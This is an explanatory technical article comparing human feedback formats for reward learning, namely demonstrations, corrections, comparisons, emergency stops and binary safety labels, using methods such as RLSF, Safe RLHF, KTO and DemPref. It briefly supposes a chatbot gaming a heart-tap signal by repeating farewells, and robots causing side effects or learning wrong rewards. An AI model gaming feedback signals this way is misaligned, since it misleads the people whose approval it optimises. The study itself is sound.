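# Choosing among demonstrations, comparisons and binary safety labels when an AI system learns what a person wants

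## How different kinds of feedback reveal what a person wants

In reward learning, a machine learning system works out what a person wants from their feedback, such as a demonstration of a task or a judgment between two attempts at it. Engineers use it because writing a goal by hand often goes wrong. For example, suppose programmers score a robot crossing a room only on the distance it travels. If the shortest path runs through a vase, the robot will break the vase while working exactly as programmed, because the score doesn't account for vases.

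The vase example comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* by Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), who imagined an office cleaning robot that knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way. They argued that a score covering only the task gives the robot no reason to protect anything else in the room, so it may do a lot of damage for a tiny gain in speed. A designer who thinks of the vase beforehand can subtract points for breaking it. But a room holds many other things the robot could damage (they mention electrical sockets and walls), and listing them all may not be feasible.

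A *state* describes the situation at one moment, including which square the robot occupies, whether a vase stands there and whether the floor has carpet. An *action* is a move to a neighbouring square. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action in every state, and following it produces a *path* of states and actions, which papers call a "trajectory". The *reward function* scores behaviour, and the robot looks for the policy with the highest expected total. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024) simulates a room with vases, where every move subtracts one point from the total and succeeds 80% of the time. Breaking a vase there counts as mild damage on carpet and severe damage on a hard floor.

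A *side effect* is an unwanted effect of doing the task that the robot's original reward function does not count. The robot can learn to avoid side effects through a *penalty function*, the part of the reward function that charges for them. Anand, Nwagwu and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive querying for reward learning from human feedback*, the journal version of the same work, write the full reward as

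R(s, a) = θ₁·R_T(s, a) + θ₂·R̂_N(s, a)

where R_T is the task reward that the robot starts with, R̂_N is the penalty it learns from feedback, and the two θs are fixed weights. Their penalties are 0 for no side effect, −5 for a mild one and −10 for a severe one. The grading matters because some damage is unavoidable. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) classifies side effects by severity and by avoidability, among other traits, and points out that an unavoidable one forces a trade-off with the task. If every route across the room hits some vase, a robot that knows only "breaking vases is bad" cannot choose between them.

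### Ways of telling the robot about the vase

In a **demonstration**, the person performs the task, or one step of it, as it should be done, for example by steering the robot round the vase to the far side of the room. In a **correction**, the person changes something the robot did or was about to do, for example by pushing it to the left as it heads towards the vase. *RLHF-Blender* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2023) classes both as instructive feedback, because the person has to come up with better behaviour.

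In evaluative feedback, the person gives only a judgement. In a **comparison**, also called a preference, the person says which of two paths is better, such as one through the vase and one around it. A **binary safety label** is a yes/no judgement on a single action or stretch of behaviour, such as whether it is safe to move forward from this square. Anand and colleagues call this "approval". With an **emergency stop**, the person halts the robot partway along its path without saying what it should have done.

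No format fully reveals what a person wants. *MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) notes that demonstrations constrain the reward only along the paths the expert takes, that comparisons do not settle trade-offs beyond the alternatives compared, and that a stop marks behaviour as unacceptable without indicating what would have been best. A yes/no label likewise does not distinguish the carpet vase from the hard-floor vase, because both get a "no".

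### One model for every format

A push, a button press and a verdict on two videos do not obviously belong on one scale. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, put them there by treating each as a choice. The person picks an option c from a set of options. A *grounding function* ψ turns each option into a robot behaviour, because the reward function can score a path across a room but cannot score a button press. Better options are then exponentially likelier:

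P(c) ∝ exp(β · r(ψ(c)))

Each option's probability is its value on the right-hand side divided by the sum of those values over every option in the set. The *rationality coefficient* β measures how reliably the person picks the better option.

To use the model with a new format, a researcher has to say what the options were and what behaviour each one stands for. Here is how Jeon and colleagues specify these for five formats.

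| Format | Option set | Grounding: the behaviour each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Every path the person could have shown | That path itself |
| Comparison | The two paths on display | That path itself |
| Correction | Every push the person could have given | The robot's planned path, bent smoothly so that it passes through the new position |
| Emergency stop | Stop the robot, or do nothing | Stop: the path so far, then standing still until time runs out. Do nothing: the whole planned path |
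| Reward or punishment | +1 or −1 | +1: the path the robot took. −1: the path the person had expected |

The person sees the full set of options only in a comparison. In a demonstration, the set is implicit. The person searches over thousands of paths that nobody could have shown them one by one, but the learner has to infer which paths those were and may be wrong.

The model lets a learner infer a preference even from an emergency stop. The person could have let the robot continue but stopped it, so the learner can conclude that standing still in front of the vase is probably better than carrying on. The model's treatment of punishment is less intuitive. Jeon and colleagues map −1 to the path the person had expected, because studies find that people reward and punish a robot relative to their expectations.

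A binary safety label may be better read as a rating with two grades than as reward or punishment. Baur and colleagues model ratings with cutpoints that divide the reward scale into grades. The person perceives the reward of a path with some noise and reports the grade whose range it falls in. With only two grades, the person answers "safe" when the perceived reward exceeds a fixed threshold. The two readings would diverge as the robot improves, because a person who punishes relative to expectations may start punishing paths they once rewarded, while the threshold for "safe" would not change.

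Anand and colleagues also use the letter ψ, but for something unrelated to grounding, which takes an option and returns a behaviour. Their *response probability* ψ(f) is the chance that the person answers a request made in format f.

### What β means

At β = 0 the person picks at random. As β grows, the probability of picking the best option approaches 1, and when β is negative the person tends to pick worse options. Jeon and colleagues derive the exponential form by assuming that the person settles for good enough, so the reward of their choice falls short of the best option's by some amount ε on average. Of all the distributions that fit this description, the exponential one has the highest entropy, which means it adds the fewest assumptions. Each ε corresponds to exactly one β, and a larger ε means a lower β.

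β multiplies the reward, so its size means nothing until someone fixes the reward's scale. Papers often leave it out, which amounts to setting it to 1, as Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, point out. They argue for measuring it separately for each format.

The error-free limit deserves its own mention because much of the theory lives there. When β is very large, an answer becomes a hard constraint: the chosen behaviour must score at least as well as the alternatives. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, take the reward to be a weighted sum of features, such as distance travelled and vases broken. Each constraint then has the form

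w · (Φ(chosen) − Φ(rejected)) ≥ 0

where w holds the weights and Φ counts up the features along a path. Geometrically, each constraint slices the space of possible weights with a flat cut and throws away one side. What survives all the cuts is the *feasible reward region*, the set of reward functions still consistent with all feedback received.

### A worked example

Suppose the robot's learner is considering just two reward functions. Both charge 1 point per move. The "careful" one also charges 4 points for a broken vase, and the "indifferent" one does not. The short path takes 6 moves and breaks the vase. The detour takes 8 moves and breaks nothing. (Both paths reach the far side, so any bonus for arriving cancels out.)

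| | Short path | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | −10 | −8 |
| Indifferent | −6 | −8 |

Both reward functions put a 2-point gap between the options, but only the careful one favors the detour. With β = 1, a person picks the option worth 2 points more with probability e² / (e² + 1) = 7.39 / 8.39, or about 88%. So a person with the careful reward function picks the detour about 88% of the time, and a person with the indifferent one picks it by mistake about 12% of the time.

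Now the learner asks for a comparison and the person picks the detour. Bayes' rule multiplies each candidate's starting probability by the chance of that answer under that candidate. If the learner started at 50% for each, this gives 0.5 × 0.88 = 0.44 for careful and 0.5 × 0.12 = 0.06 for indifferent. Dividing each by their sum, 0.5, gives 88% and 12%. A learner that started at only 10% for careful would end at about 45%.

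How much the learner infers from the answer depends heavily on the assumed β. With β = 0, it would have learned nothing. With β = 5, the same answer would have moved it from 50% to above 99.99%, which is dangerously confident if the person was distracted.

Next, the person gives a correction, pushing the robot off the short path and onto the detour. For simplicity, follow Larian and colleagues and treat this as a choice between the corrected path and the original one. Shoving a heavy robot is clumsier than pointing at a screen, so let β be 0.5 for corrections. The 2-point gap now gives 73% and 27%. To combine answers in different formats, the learner multiplies their likelihoods:

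P(all answers | r) = P(answer 1 | r) × P(answer 2 | r) × …

Each factor has its own option set, grounding and β. The product is 0.88 × 0.73 ≈ 0.64 for "careful" and 0.12 × 0.27 ≈ 0.03 for "indifferent", so a learner that started at 50% on "careful" is now at about 95%. Nobody had to decide by hand how many comparisons one correction is worth. Baur and colleagues present this as an advantage of their system, since earlier methods often combined formats using manually weighted terms.

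The learner can multiply the probabilities of a person's answers only if the answers are independent given the reward function. This means that if the learner already knew what the person wanted, one answer wouldn't help it predict the next. The assumption fails when one cause distorts several answers. If a sofa hides the vase from the person's chair, it affects both their comparison and their failure to press the stop button, and the learner counts one misperception as two pieces of evidence. Jeon and colleagues consider the assumption natural when the learner chooses the feedback format, but they drop it when the person can choose, since that choice is itself informative.

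### Where the model can go wrong

The weak point in inferring what a person wants from their choices is the assumption about which options they considered. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive, flashy pack of peanuts because they never noticed the cheap plain pack with more peanuts in it. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both will conclude that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

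The same researchers simulated a person in a small grid with lava and a goal square, who considered only paths that end at the goal. The one path that avoided the lava did not end there, so the person demonstrated a long path through some lava. The robot assumed that the person had considered the lava-free path and rejected it, so it learned a badly wrong reward function and acted on it. Under symmetric conditions, such mistakes cause no harm on average when the truly best option is in both the person's real set of options and the set the robot assumes, and one set contains the other. The harm was worst when the best option was only in the robot's assumed set, and the two sets overlapped without either containing the other. In the extreme case, the robot moves towards the opposite of the true reward.

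Even a correct option set can be unusable. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) argues that the set behind a demonstration may be infinite, in which case the learner cannot compute the total needed to turn scores into probabilities. Ghosal and colleagues point out that when moves sometimes fail, nobody can choose a whole path in advance. They therefore treat a demonstration as a series of choices, one action at a time, and score each action by the reward it leads to later.

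Researchers have not agreed on a model of the emergency stop either. Ghosal and colleagues assume that the person sees the whole planned path and chooses when to end it, so the options are stopping times. Baur and colleagues assume that the robot's mistakes add up in the person's mind, with older ones fading, and that the chance of a stop rises with the running total. In their model, the exact moment of the stop is also evidence of what the person wants.

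The most recent work is on corrections. A push to the left takes the robot away from the vase but may also bring it nearer the sofa and lengthen the trip, and the learner cannot tell which of these the person cared about. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026) therefore let the person edit the scene instead. The person moves the vase while the robot's motion stays the same, so only the vase can explain the edit. In *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) warn against reading a correction as ideal behaviour, since it may only be an acceptable recovery from a bad position. On 876 corrections from 120 people, treating the corrected path as better than the one it replaced worked well for inferring the person's goal. The robot's behaviour leading up to the intervention helped more with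 predicting when people would step in.

### Which format to ask for next

So far the person has supplied feedback and the learner has interpreted it. A learner that can ask questions also needs a way to say how useful a question is before it hears the answer. The usual measure is *expected information gain*: how much an answer is expected to reduce the learner's uncertainty about the reward function. For a question q with possible answers c, Ghosal and colleagues write it as

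EIG(q) = Σ_c P(c | q) · D_KL( P(r | c, q) ‖ P(r) )

P(r) is the learner's belief before the answer, and P(r | c, q) is its belief afterwards. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the second differs from the first. The sum weights each possible answer by how likely the learner thinks it is. In the worked example, the learner starts with two equally likely candidates, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. Comparing the short path with the detour has an expected gain of about 0.47 bits. Comparing two detours of equal length that both miss the vase has an expected gain of zero, because either answer is equally likely under both candidates.

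What divides the field is which format a learner should ask for next.

Some researchers use one simple format throughout. In *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (2024), the task reward is given and an evaluator labels segments of behaviour safe or unsafe. Others start with demonstrations to get a rough picture of the reward quickly, then refine it with comparisons. Jeon and colleagues propose that the learner request the format with the highest expected information gain. Anand and colleagues object that an informative question is of little use if it tires the person or goes unanswered. Their *adaptive feedback selection* (AFS) chooses both the situations to ask about and the format, using learning progress and the query cost C(f) and response probability ψ(f) of each format f.

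## The case for one simple format

A designer who settles on one format in advance doesn't have to decide which format to ask for next. Every extra format needs its own interface, option set, grounding and β, and a mistake in any of them distorts what the robot learns. With a single format, the designer has only one model of human error to build and check. The designer can also ignore the response probability ψ(f) if it depends only on the format, because it then scales the value of every question by the same factor and doesn't change their ranking.

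Binary safety labels are a natural candidate. *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* favours them over numerical scores because people find yes/no judgements more intuitive and give numbers less consistently. Its method, Reinforcement Learning from Safety Feedback (RLSF), starts with a robot that knows its task reward but not what is unsafe. Instead of subtracting a penalty from the reward, RLSF adds up a separate *cost* and holds it under a limit:

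maximise E[Σ r(s, a)] subject to E[Σ c(s, a)] ≤ c_max

The cost c is 1 for an unsafe step (an action in a particular state) and 0 for a safe one. The designer supplies the limit c_max.

### From labelled stretches to single steps

The robot runs its current policy, and an evaluator reviews some of the resulting paths in segments, labeling a segment unsafe if anything unsafe happens in it. The learner has to work out which steps made a segment unsafe.

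Let p_t be the learner's estimate that step t is safe. A segment is safe only if all its steps are, so its probability of being safe is the product of the p_t. With y = 1 for a "safe" label and y = 0 for "unsafe", the obvious loss to minimise is

L = −[ y · Σ log p_t + (1 − y) · log(1 − Π p_t) ]

This breaks down on long segments. If each of 1,000 steps has a 99% chance of being safe, the product is about 0.00004, and training becomes unstable. RLSF therefore replaces 1 − Π p_t with Π (1 − p_t):

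L_sur = −[ y · Σ log p_t + (1 − y) · Σ log(1 − p_t) ]

The new loss gives each step the label of its segment, so safe steps in unsafe segments are wrongly labeled unsafe. This turns the problem into ordinary classification with some incorrect labels. The best safety estimate for a step is then the share of its appearances that fall in safe segments. RLSF gives the step a cost of 1 if that share is below one half.

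Suppose the evaluator labels ten whole paths. All ten go through a doorway, and seven then break the vase. The doorway scores 3/10 and counts as unsafe, although nothing is wrong with it. The vase's square appears only in the seven unsafe paths, so it scores 0. If the robot then makes 20 safe trips through the doorway, the doorway's score rises to 23/30 and it no longer counts as unsafe.

If the labels are correct and cover every state, RLSF may mark safe steps as unsafe but never the reverse, so a policy that stays within the limit on the learned cost also stays within it on the true cost. The drawback is that the policy may be too cautious. Only single-step segments guarantee that no safe step is marked unsafe.

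### Which behaviour to show

To find new behaviour for the evaluator to label, RLSF groups similar states, tracks which ones have already been labelled, and shows the evaluator every path with at least a set number of unlabelled states. The number of queries falls automatically as the robot's behaviour settles down. In the paper's comparison, this method used about 1,950 queries and worked better than showing random paths or those whose labels the learner was least sure of, both with a budget of 2,000.

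### Results in simulation

The researchers compared RLSF with PPO-Lagrangian, a standard algorithm that had access to the true cost. The table shows six of their eleven benchmark tasks. RLSF's figures are averages over six runs, while PPO-Lagrangian's come from its best run.

| Task | One label covers | Reward, RLSF | Reward, true cost known | Safety, RLSF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point Circle | Whole episode | 36.4 | 45.3 | 1.9% of steps unsafe |
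| HalfCheetah | Whole episode | 2,113 | 2,787 | 0.06% of steps unsafe |
| Walker2d | Whole episode | 2,783 | 2,947 | 0.05% of steps unsafe |
| Point Goal | One step | 24.7 | 26.2 | Cost 35.1, limit 40 |
| Car Goal | One step | 24.3 | 27.4 | Cost 41.3, limit 40 |
| Point Push | One step | 2.7 | 6.0 | Cost 30.5, limit 35 |

The first three tasks restrict where a robot goes or how fast it runs, and one label per episode was enough. The Goal and Push tasks have small obstacles that the robot touches only briefly, so the researchers labelled every step. They did the same in a driving simulator, where an untrained policy was so unsafe that every long segment would have been labelled unsafe. The hardest tasks therefore needed the most labels, which weakens the claim that the method takes little labelling effort. A script with access to the true cost supplied all the labels, so the results don't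 show how well the method works when people make labelling mistakes.

The learned cost carried over to a different robot body. The researchers learned it with Point, a simple robot, and left out readings of the robot's own motion so that the cost depended only on its surroundings. They then used it to train Doggo, a four-legged robot, with no new labels, and compared the results with training on the true cost. On the Circle task, Doggo earned a reward of 2.00 with the learned cost and 2.69 with the true cost, and the share of unsafe steps was 0.18% against 0.63%. On the Goal task, its reward was 1.20 against 1.45, and its measured cost was 37.3 against 40.9.

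There is a theoretical reason why learning from coarse labels is inefficient. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* (2025) bounds how much reward a learner loses while learning from yes/no feedback on segments of an episode. The bounds depend on exp(H·r_max / 2m), where H is the number of steps in an episode, r_max the largest reward per step and m the number of segments. If H·r_max is 10, this factor is about 148 with one segment and 2.7 with five. When the evaluator gives each segment a total score instead, dividing the episode into more segments barely helps. A follow-up, *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation* (2026), lets the algorithm choose where to divide an episode after seeing it.

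### Learning the limit as well

RLSF requires a known cost limit, c_max, but someone who can recognise unacceptable driving may not be able to give that limit as a number. *TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2025) removes this requirement. Its evaluator says only whether a run has become unacceptable by a given point, after which the run cannot become acceptable again. A neural network takes the run as input and assigns each step a factor P_t between 0 and 1. The product of the factors is the predicted chance that the run is still acceptable, so a step that makes it drop sharply is treated as responsible for the failure. The cost of a step is −log P_t and the limit is −log d, where d is the share of runs the designer wants to be acceptable (0.9 in most experiments).

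With 1,000 labelled runs per task, average cost stayed under the hidden limit of 25 on all 12 tasks. But a labelled run can involve many verdicts. In the four MuJoCo locomotion tasks, the simulated evaluator gave one every 20 steps, or 50 on a 1,000-step run. When Low and colleagues allowed only one verdict at the end of each run, cost exceeded the limit on two of four tasks even with 5,000 runs.

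They also flipped some labels at random to imitate human error. They describe the method as robust to moderate noise, which seems generous. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, average cost rose from 18.0 to 33.9 with 5% of labels wrong, and to 49.0 with 20% wrong. At 20%, cost exceeded the limit on three of the four tasks they tested.

In a small test with human labels, a person judged whether a simulated cheetah fell over in 100 runs for each of three training attempts. The resulting policies stayed upright in 20 of 30 test runs (66.7%), against 15 of 30 (50.0%) for RLSF. Thirty runs per method are too few to settle which is better.

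### Good and bad answers from a language model

Developers often train language models on comparisons between two answers to the same prompt. Direct preference optimization (DPO), for example, makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the other. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) introduced Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), which needs only single answers labelled good or bad. It draws on prospect theory, which holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point.

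For a prompt x and an answer y, let r = log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]. This measures how much likelier the model in training is to give the answer than a fixed reference model, usually its starting version. The reference point z₀ is the average of r over the model's own answers. KTO assigns each labelled answer a value:

v = λ_D · σ(k(r − z₀)) if the answer is good

v = λ_U · σ(k(z₀ − r)) if it is bad

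The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The λs weight good and bad examples, and k sets how quickly the value levels off. The paper calls k "β", but it is not the rationality coefficient. Training minimises the average of λ − v, where λ is the weight for each answer's label.

If the model makes a good answer more likely only by drifting away from its starting version in general, the reference point z₀ rises too and the value doesn't improve. Because the value levels off, examples with extreme values of r hardly affect training. This protects the model from mislabelled answers, but it can also make the model fail to learn from correct answers that are hard to learn.

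Ethayarajh and colleagues split each comparison into two labels, good for the winner and bad for the loser. KTO, which learns from these labels, matched or beat DPO, which learns from the comparisons, in models from 1 billion to 30 billion parameters. In one test on school mathematics problems, replacing DPO with KTO raised the score from 40.0 to 53.5. A 7-billion-parameter model still did better with KTO than with DPO after the researchers threw away 90% of the good examples. The researchers expect DPO to work better when comparisons contain little noise and few contradictions.

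These labels came from comparisons, though, so "good" meant only "better than the other answer". Someone judging each answer on its own might have called both bad.

Two later tests compare the formats more directly. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, took a set of comparisons and kept one answer from each, labelled good if it had won. A reward model trained on these labels was 3% less accurate at predicting preferences than one trained on the full comparisons, and the gap became marginal above 100,000 samples. *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) used labels that were binary from the start, based on whether a program passed its tests. Training on these labels with KTO scored higher than training on pairs with DPO on five of seven measures, but never by more than 0.012. The code result is good evidence that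 a model can learn as much from binary labels as from pairs when the labels are reliable, but it is weaker evidence about human judgements of safety.

### Keeping safety apart from helpfulness

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) used binary labels only for safety. A refusal to explain how to commit a crime is safe but unhelpful, so a person who gives one overall preference must decide how to weigh safety against helpfulness. The study's annotators instead labelled each answer safe or unsafe, then ranked answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. Agreement between annotators was 69.0% on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, compared with 61.7% for a single overall preference.

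The helpfulness rankings train a reward model R. The safety labels and harmlessness rankings train a cost model C with the loss

L_C = −log σ(C(y_w) − C(y_l)) − log σ(s_w · C(y_w)) − log σ(s_l · C(y_l))

averaged over the data. Here y_w is the more harmful answer of a pair, y_l is the less harmful one, and s is +1 for an unsafe answer and −1 for a safe one. The first term learns from the comparison. The other two treat each label as a comparison with an imaginary answer that sits exactly on the border of safety and has a cost of 0.

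Binary safety labels fix the zero point of the cost function at the border between safe and unsafe behaviour. Comparisons alone can't do this because, as *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) points out, two cost functions can rank all behaviour identically and still disagree about whether a policy is within its limit.

Training then maximises average reward while holding average cost under a limit:

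min over θ, max over λ ≥ 0: −J_R(θ) + λ · J_C(θ)

θ stands for the language model's parameters, J_R is the average reward, and J_C is the average cost plus a margin that sets how strict the limit is. The multiplier λ rises when the model exceeds the limit and falls when it complies. Dai and colleagues tried seven fixed weights in place of λ, and none balanced the two goals as well. After three rounds of training, including deliberate attempts from the second round onwards to provoke harmful answers, the share of harmful answers fell from 53.08% to 2.45%.

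Safe RLHF supports using separate safety labels, but not relying on them alone. When the researchers took the harm score from a safety classifier, without the harmlessness rankings, harmlessness improved much less than with them.

Later work has challenged other parts of Safe RLHF's design. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) objects that it gives no formal guarantee that the trained model will meet the safety limit. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) considers it more realistic to assume that people's preferences mix several goals, and its method learns from these mixed preferences. According to *BSO* (2026), SafeDPO has no cost model and uses the safety labels to edit the comparisons. When a person preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one, SafeDPO reverses the preference.

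### What a yes/no label leaves out

A binary safety label does not record how bad something is, so RLSF gives the same penalty for the vase on carpet as for the one on a hard floor.

A binary label also doesn't record why someone chose it. Han and colleagues trained a Meta chatbot partly on whether users had tapped a heart on a message. Users did this on about 0.1% of messages, and those who tap hearts may not be typical. The version that gave hearts the most weight received 28% more of them. But users often gave hearts to warm farewells, and training for hearts could produce a chatbot that said goodbye turn after turn. Low and colleagues suggest adding severity grades and short notes on what went wrong as next steps for their own method.

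A "no" also doesn't show the robot what to do instead. If the robot can move in four directions and the evaluator rejects one, three remain. A demonstration would have shown it a good direction straight away.

The usual reply is that labels take so little effort that people can give enough of them to make up for these weaknesses. More labels do help the system work out which step was to blame, if the examples vary. The system stopped blaming the doorway because the robot sometimes went through it without breaking the vase. If every trip had ended in a breakage, more labels would not have helped.

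Collecting more labels also corrects independent errors. If each label is right 80% of the time, a majority of five is right 94% of the time. More labels don't correct errors with a shared cause, such as the sofa that hides the vase from every labeler.

Many binary safety labels together can even reveal how severe damage is, provided the people giving them are somewhat inconsistent. Suppose mild damage has a reward of −5, severe damage has a reward of −10, and the threshold for "safe" is −3. If the chance of a "safe" label is σ(reward + 3), mild damage gets one about 12% of the time and severe damage about 0.1%. Fifty labels on each would usually be enough to tell them apart. A perfectly consistent evaluator would label both "unsafe" every time, so the learner could never distinguish them.

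With binary safety labels, a robot has to learn what to do instead of an unsafe action by trial and error, because the evaluator can only judge what the robot does or proposes. Breaking vases is harmless in a simulator, but in a real room, a policy that learns from labels on its own runs may have to break some before anyone can label the breakage unsafe.

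## The case for demonstrations first and comparisons afterwards

A demonstration can spare the robot some of this trial and error, because the person shows it a safe way across the room before it has moved. But one detour round the vase doesn't show how long a detour the person would accept to save it. A comparison can test this by having the person choose between a very long detour and a short path that breaks the vase. Some researchers therefore collect demonstrations first, to rule out most reward functions quickly, and then use comparisons to settle which of the rest is right.

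Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, built DemPref, a method for robots to learn from demonstrations first and comparisons afterwards. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2021), in *Learning reward functions from diverse sources of human feedback*, changed how DemPref picks questions. They also added a proof about the order of demonstrations and comparisons, and a rule for when to stop asking questions.

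### From a demonstration to a first guess

DemPref takes the reward of a path to be w · Φ, a weighted sum of its features. It starts with a uniform belief over the weights w. After demonstrations ξ₁ to ξ_L, the belief becomes

b₀(w) ∝ exp(β_D · w · [Φ(ξ₁) + … + Φ(ξ_L)])

where β_D is the rationality coefficient for demonstrations. Weights that give the demonstrated paths a high reward become more likely. No weights drop to zero, so later answers can overturn a misleading demonstration. Bıyık and colleagues set β_D to only 0.02 in most of their simulations.

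The formula omits the total over all possible paths that the full choice model divides by, although that total also depends on w. In the vase example, the detour is worth −8 under both the careful and the indifferent reward function, so the formula would leave the belief at 50–50 after a demonstration of the detour, while the full model would move it towards "careful". The omission matters less with features such as average distance from an obstacle, which DemPref's robot-arm task uses, because a path that keeps clear of the obstacle scores higher under weights that value distance.

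### Choosing the comparisons

The learner now asks for comparisons one at a time and updates its belief after each answer. The 2019 version mainly chose them by *volume removal*, which picks the question expected to eliminate the most probability from the current belief. In practice this favours questions whose answers the learner can't predict. Bıyık and colleagues proved that comparing a path with itself is one of the highest-scoring questions under this rule, even though the answer, which is perfectly unpredictable, teaches the learner nothing.

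They replaced volume removal with expected information gain, which they rewrite in a revealing way:

gain = H(answer) − E_w[ H(answer | w) ]

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The first term is the learner's uncertainty about what the person will answer. The second is the person's own uncertainty, averaged over the reward functions they might have. Comparing the short path with the detour scores 1 − 0.53 = 0.47 bits. Comparing two equally long detours scores 1 − 1 = 0, because the person would have to choose at random. Volume removal gives both questions the same score.

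Bıyık and colleagues checked whether people notice the difference. Fifteen people answered questions about two simulated tasks, and twelve people answered questions about a physical robot arm. The questions came in random order, 15 from each rule. People rated the information-gain questions as significantly easier in all three tasks, and in the two simulated tasks they also reported significantly fewer pairs that they couldn't tell apart.

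### The proof that demonstrations should come first

Take two learners that will receive the same demonstrations D and ask the same number of questions. One sees D first and gets answers q\* to questions chosen in the light of it. The other asks first, gets answers q̃, and sees D afterwards. Writing I(w; ·) for information about the weights, the proof has three lines:

I(w; D, q\*) = I(w; D) + I(w; q\* | D)

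≥ I(w; D) + I(w; q̃ | D)

= I(w; q̃, D)

The first and last lines use the chain rule: the information from two sources equals the information from one plus what the other adds to it. The middle line uses the fact that questions chosen with knowledge of D add at least as much information to D as questions chosen without it.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that the person cares about the vase and a 50% chance that they care about the robot bumping the sofa, and that all answers are free of error. The demonstration happens to show whether they care about the vase. A learner that has already seen it asks about the sofa and ends up with 2 bits of information. A learner that asks first has no reason to prefer either question. If it asks about the vase, the demonstration adds nothing new, and the learner ends up with 1 bit.

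The proof assumes that the demonstrations are *passive*, meaning that neither the learner nor the timing affects what the person demonstrates. If the learner can choose the situation, a demonstration is also a kind of question, and the proof no longer shows which format should come first. Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that with several active sources, the best order may depend on how informative and how costly each one is. Their argument therefore supports using passive data before asking active questions, whatever the format. It also assumes that the learner has the right model of how people err in each format.

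The middle line also has a gap. It is certain for a single question, but for a series it is certain only if the learner plans the best series as a whole. DemPref picks one question at a time, and Bıyık and colleagues concede that doing this with information gain has no theoretical guarantees.

### When to stop asking

Bıyık and colleagues give each question Q a cost c(Q), such as the time it takes to answer, and have the learner ask whichever question has the highest gain minus cost. The learner stops when every question's cost exceeds its gain.

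Suppose a question is worth asking only if it would gain the learner more than 0.3 bits. The vase comparison would gain 0.47 bits, so the learner asks it, and its belief moves to 88–12. Asking it again would gain only 0.21 bits, so the learner stops unless another question would gain more than 0.3.

The proof relies on diminishing returns. On average, the learner gains less from a question after seeing other answers, so the gain from any k questions is at most k times the gain from the best single question available now. If that question isn't worth asking, neither is the whole batch. This holds for a list of questions fixed in advance, but it doesn't rule out that a first answer would point the learner to an unusually good second question, which would make the pair worth asking even though neither question is worth asking alone.

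The stopping rule also requires converting a person's effort into bits. Bıyık and colleagues tuned this conversion on 100 simulated users and tested it on 100 others. The rule then stopped close to the point where total gain minus total cost was highest.

### How well DemPref works

The clearest result is that one demonstration reduces the number of comparisons a learner needs. The table shows how many comparisons a learner with no demonstrations needed to match a learner with one demonstration and 10 comparisons.

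| Simulated task | Comparisons needed without a demonstration |
|---|---|
| Driving on a highway | 30 |
| Landing a spacecraft | 35 |
| Reaching with a robot arm | 20 |

Using three demonstrations instead of one improved learning somewhat in the driving and landing tasks but slowed it in the arm task, where good demonstrations are harder to produce. Palan and colleagues settled on one demonstration as the reliable choice.

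Bıyık and colleagues also tested the order, with one demonstration, 15 comparisons and 100 simulated users in each of four tasks. Giving the demonstration first led to consistently better estimates of the weights, but the differences were small. They used only one demonstration because the gap between the two orders became very small with more. Leaving the demonstration out hurt the estimates far more than giving it after the comparisons, especially over the first few questions. These simulations are good evidence for including a demonstration, but much weaker evidence that it has to come first.

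In a user study, 15 people taught a physical robot arm to reach a goal while avoiding a block and staying low. Each person trained it once with five demonstrations and once with DemPref, which used one demonstration and 15 comparisons. They rated the DemPref robot better at the task and preferred DemPref for future use (p = 0.02 for both). Many had trouble steering the arm from a keyboard. The robot that learned only from demonstrations often didn't reach for the goal, because it had learned to put avoiding the block above almost everything else. But people did not find DemPref significantly easier to use (p = 0.30), and several complained about waiting about 45 seconds for each question. No group used comparisons alone or gave them first, so the study supports adding comparisons to demonstrations but doesn't show which should come first.

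### Atari games

A year before DemPref, researchers at DeepMind and OpenAI tried the same sequence on a larger scale. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, trained agents on nine video games without access to the score. The agent first learned to imitate an expert's recorded play, usually a handful of games. An annotator then compared pairs of 1.7-second clips of the agent's own play. A neural network learned a reward function from these comparisons, the agent trained on that reward, and the annotator compared new clips as the agent's play changed. The full schedule had 500 comparisons at the start and 6,300 over the rest of training.

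The table gives scores for six of the games. All the agents were trained with 6,800 comparisons from a script that read the true score. Those in the third column also got automatic comparisons that ranked clips of the expert above clips of the agent's early play.

| Game | Comparisons only | Demonstrations, then comparisons | Expert's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q\*bert | 5,800 | 14,000 | 89,210 |
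| Beamrider | 3,000 | 4,100 | 16,204 |
| Pong | 19 | 19 | −8 |
| Breakout | 100 | 85 | 38 |
| Enduro | 1,600 | 1,200 | 641 |
| Seaquest | 1,000 | 500 | 74,374 |

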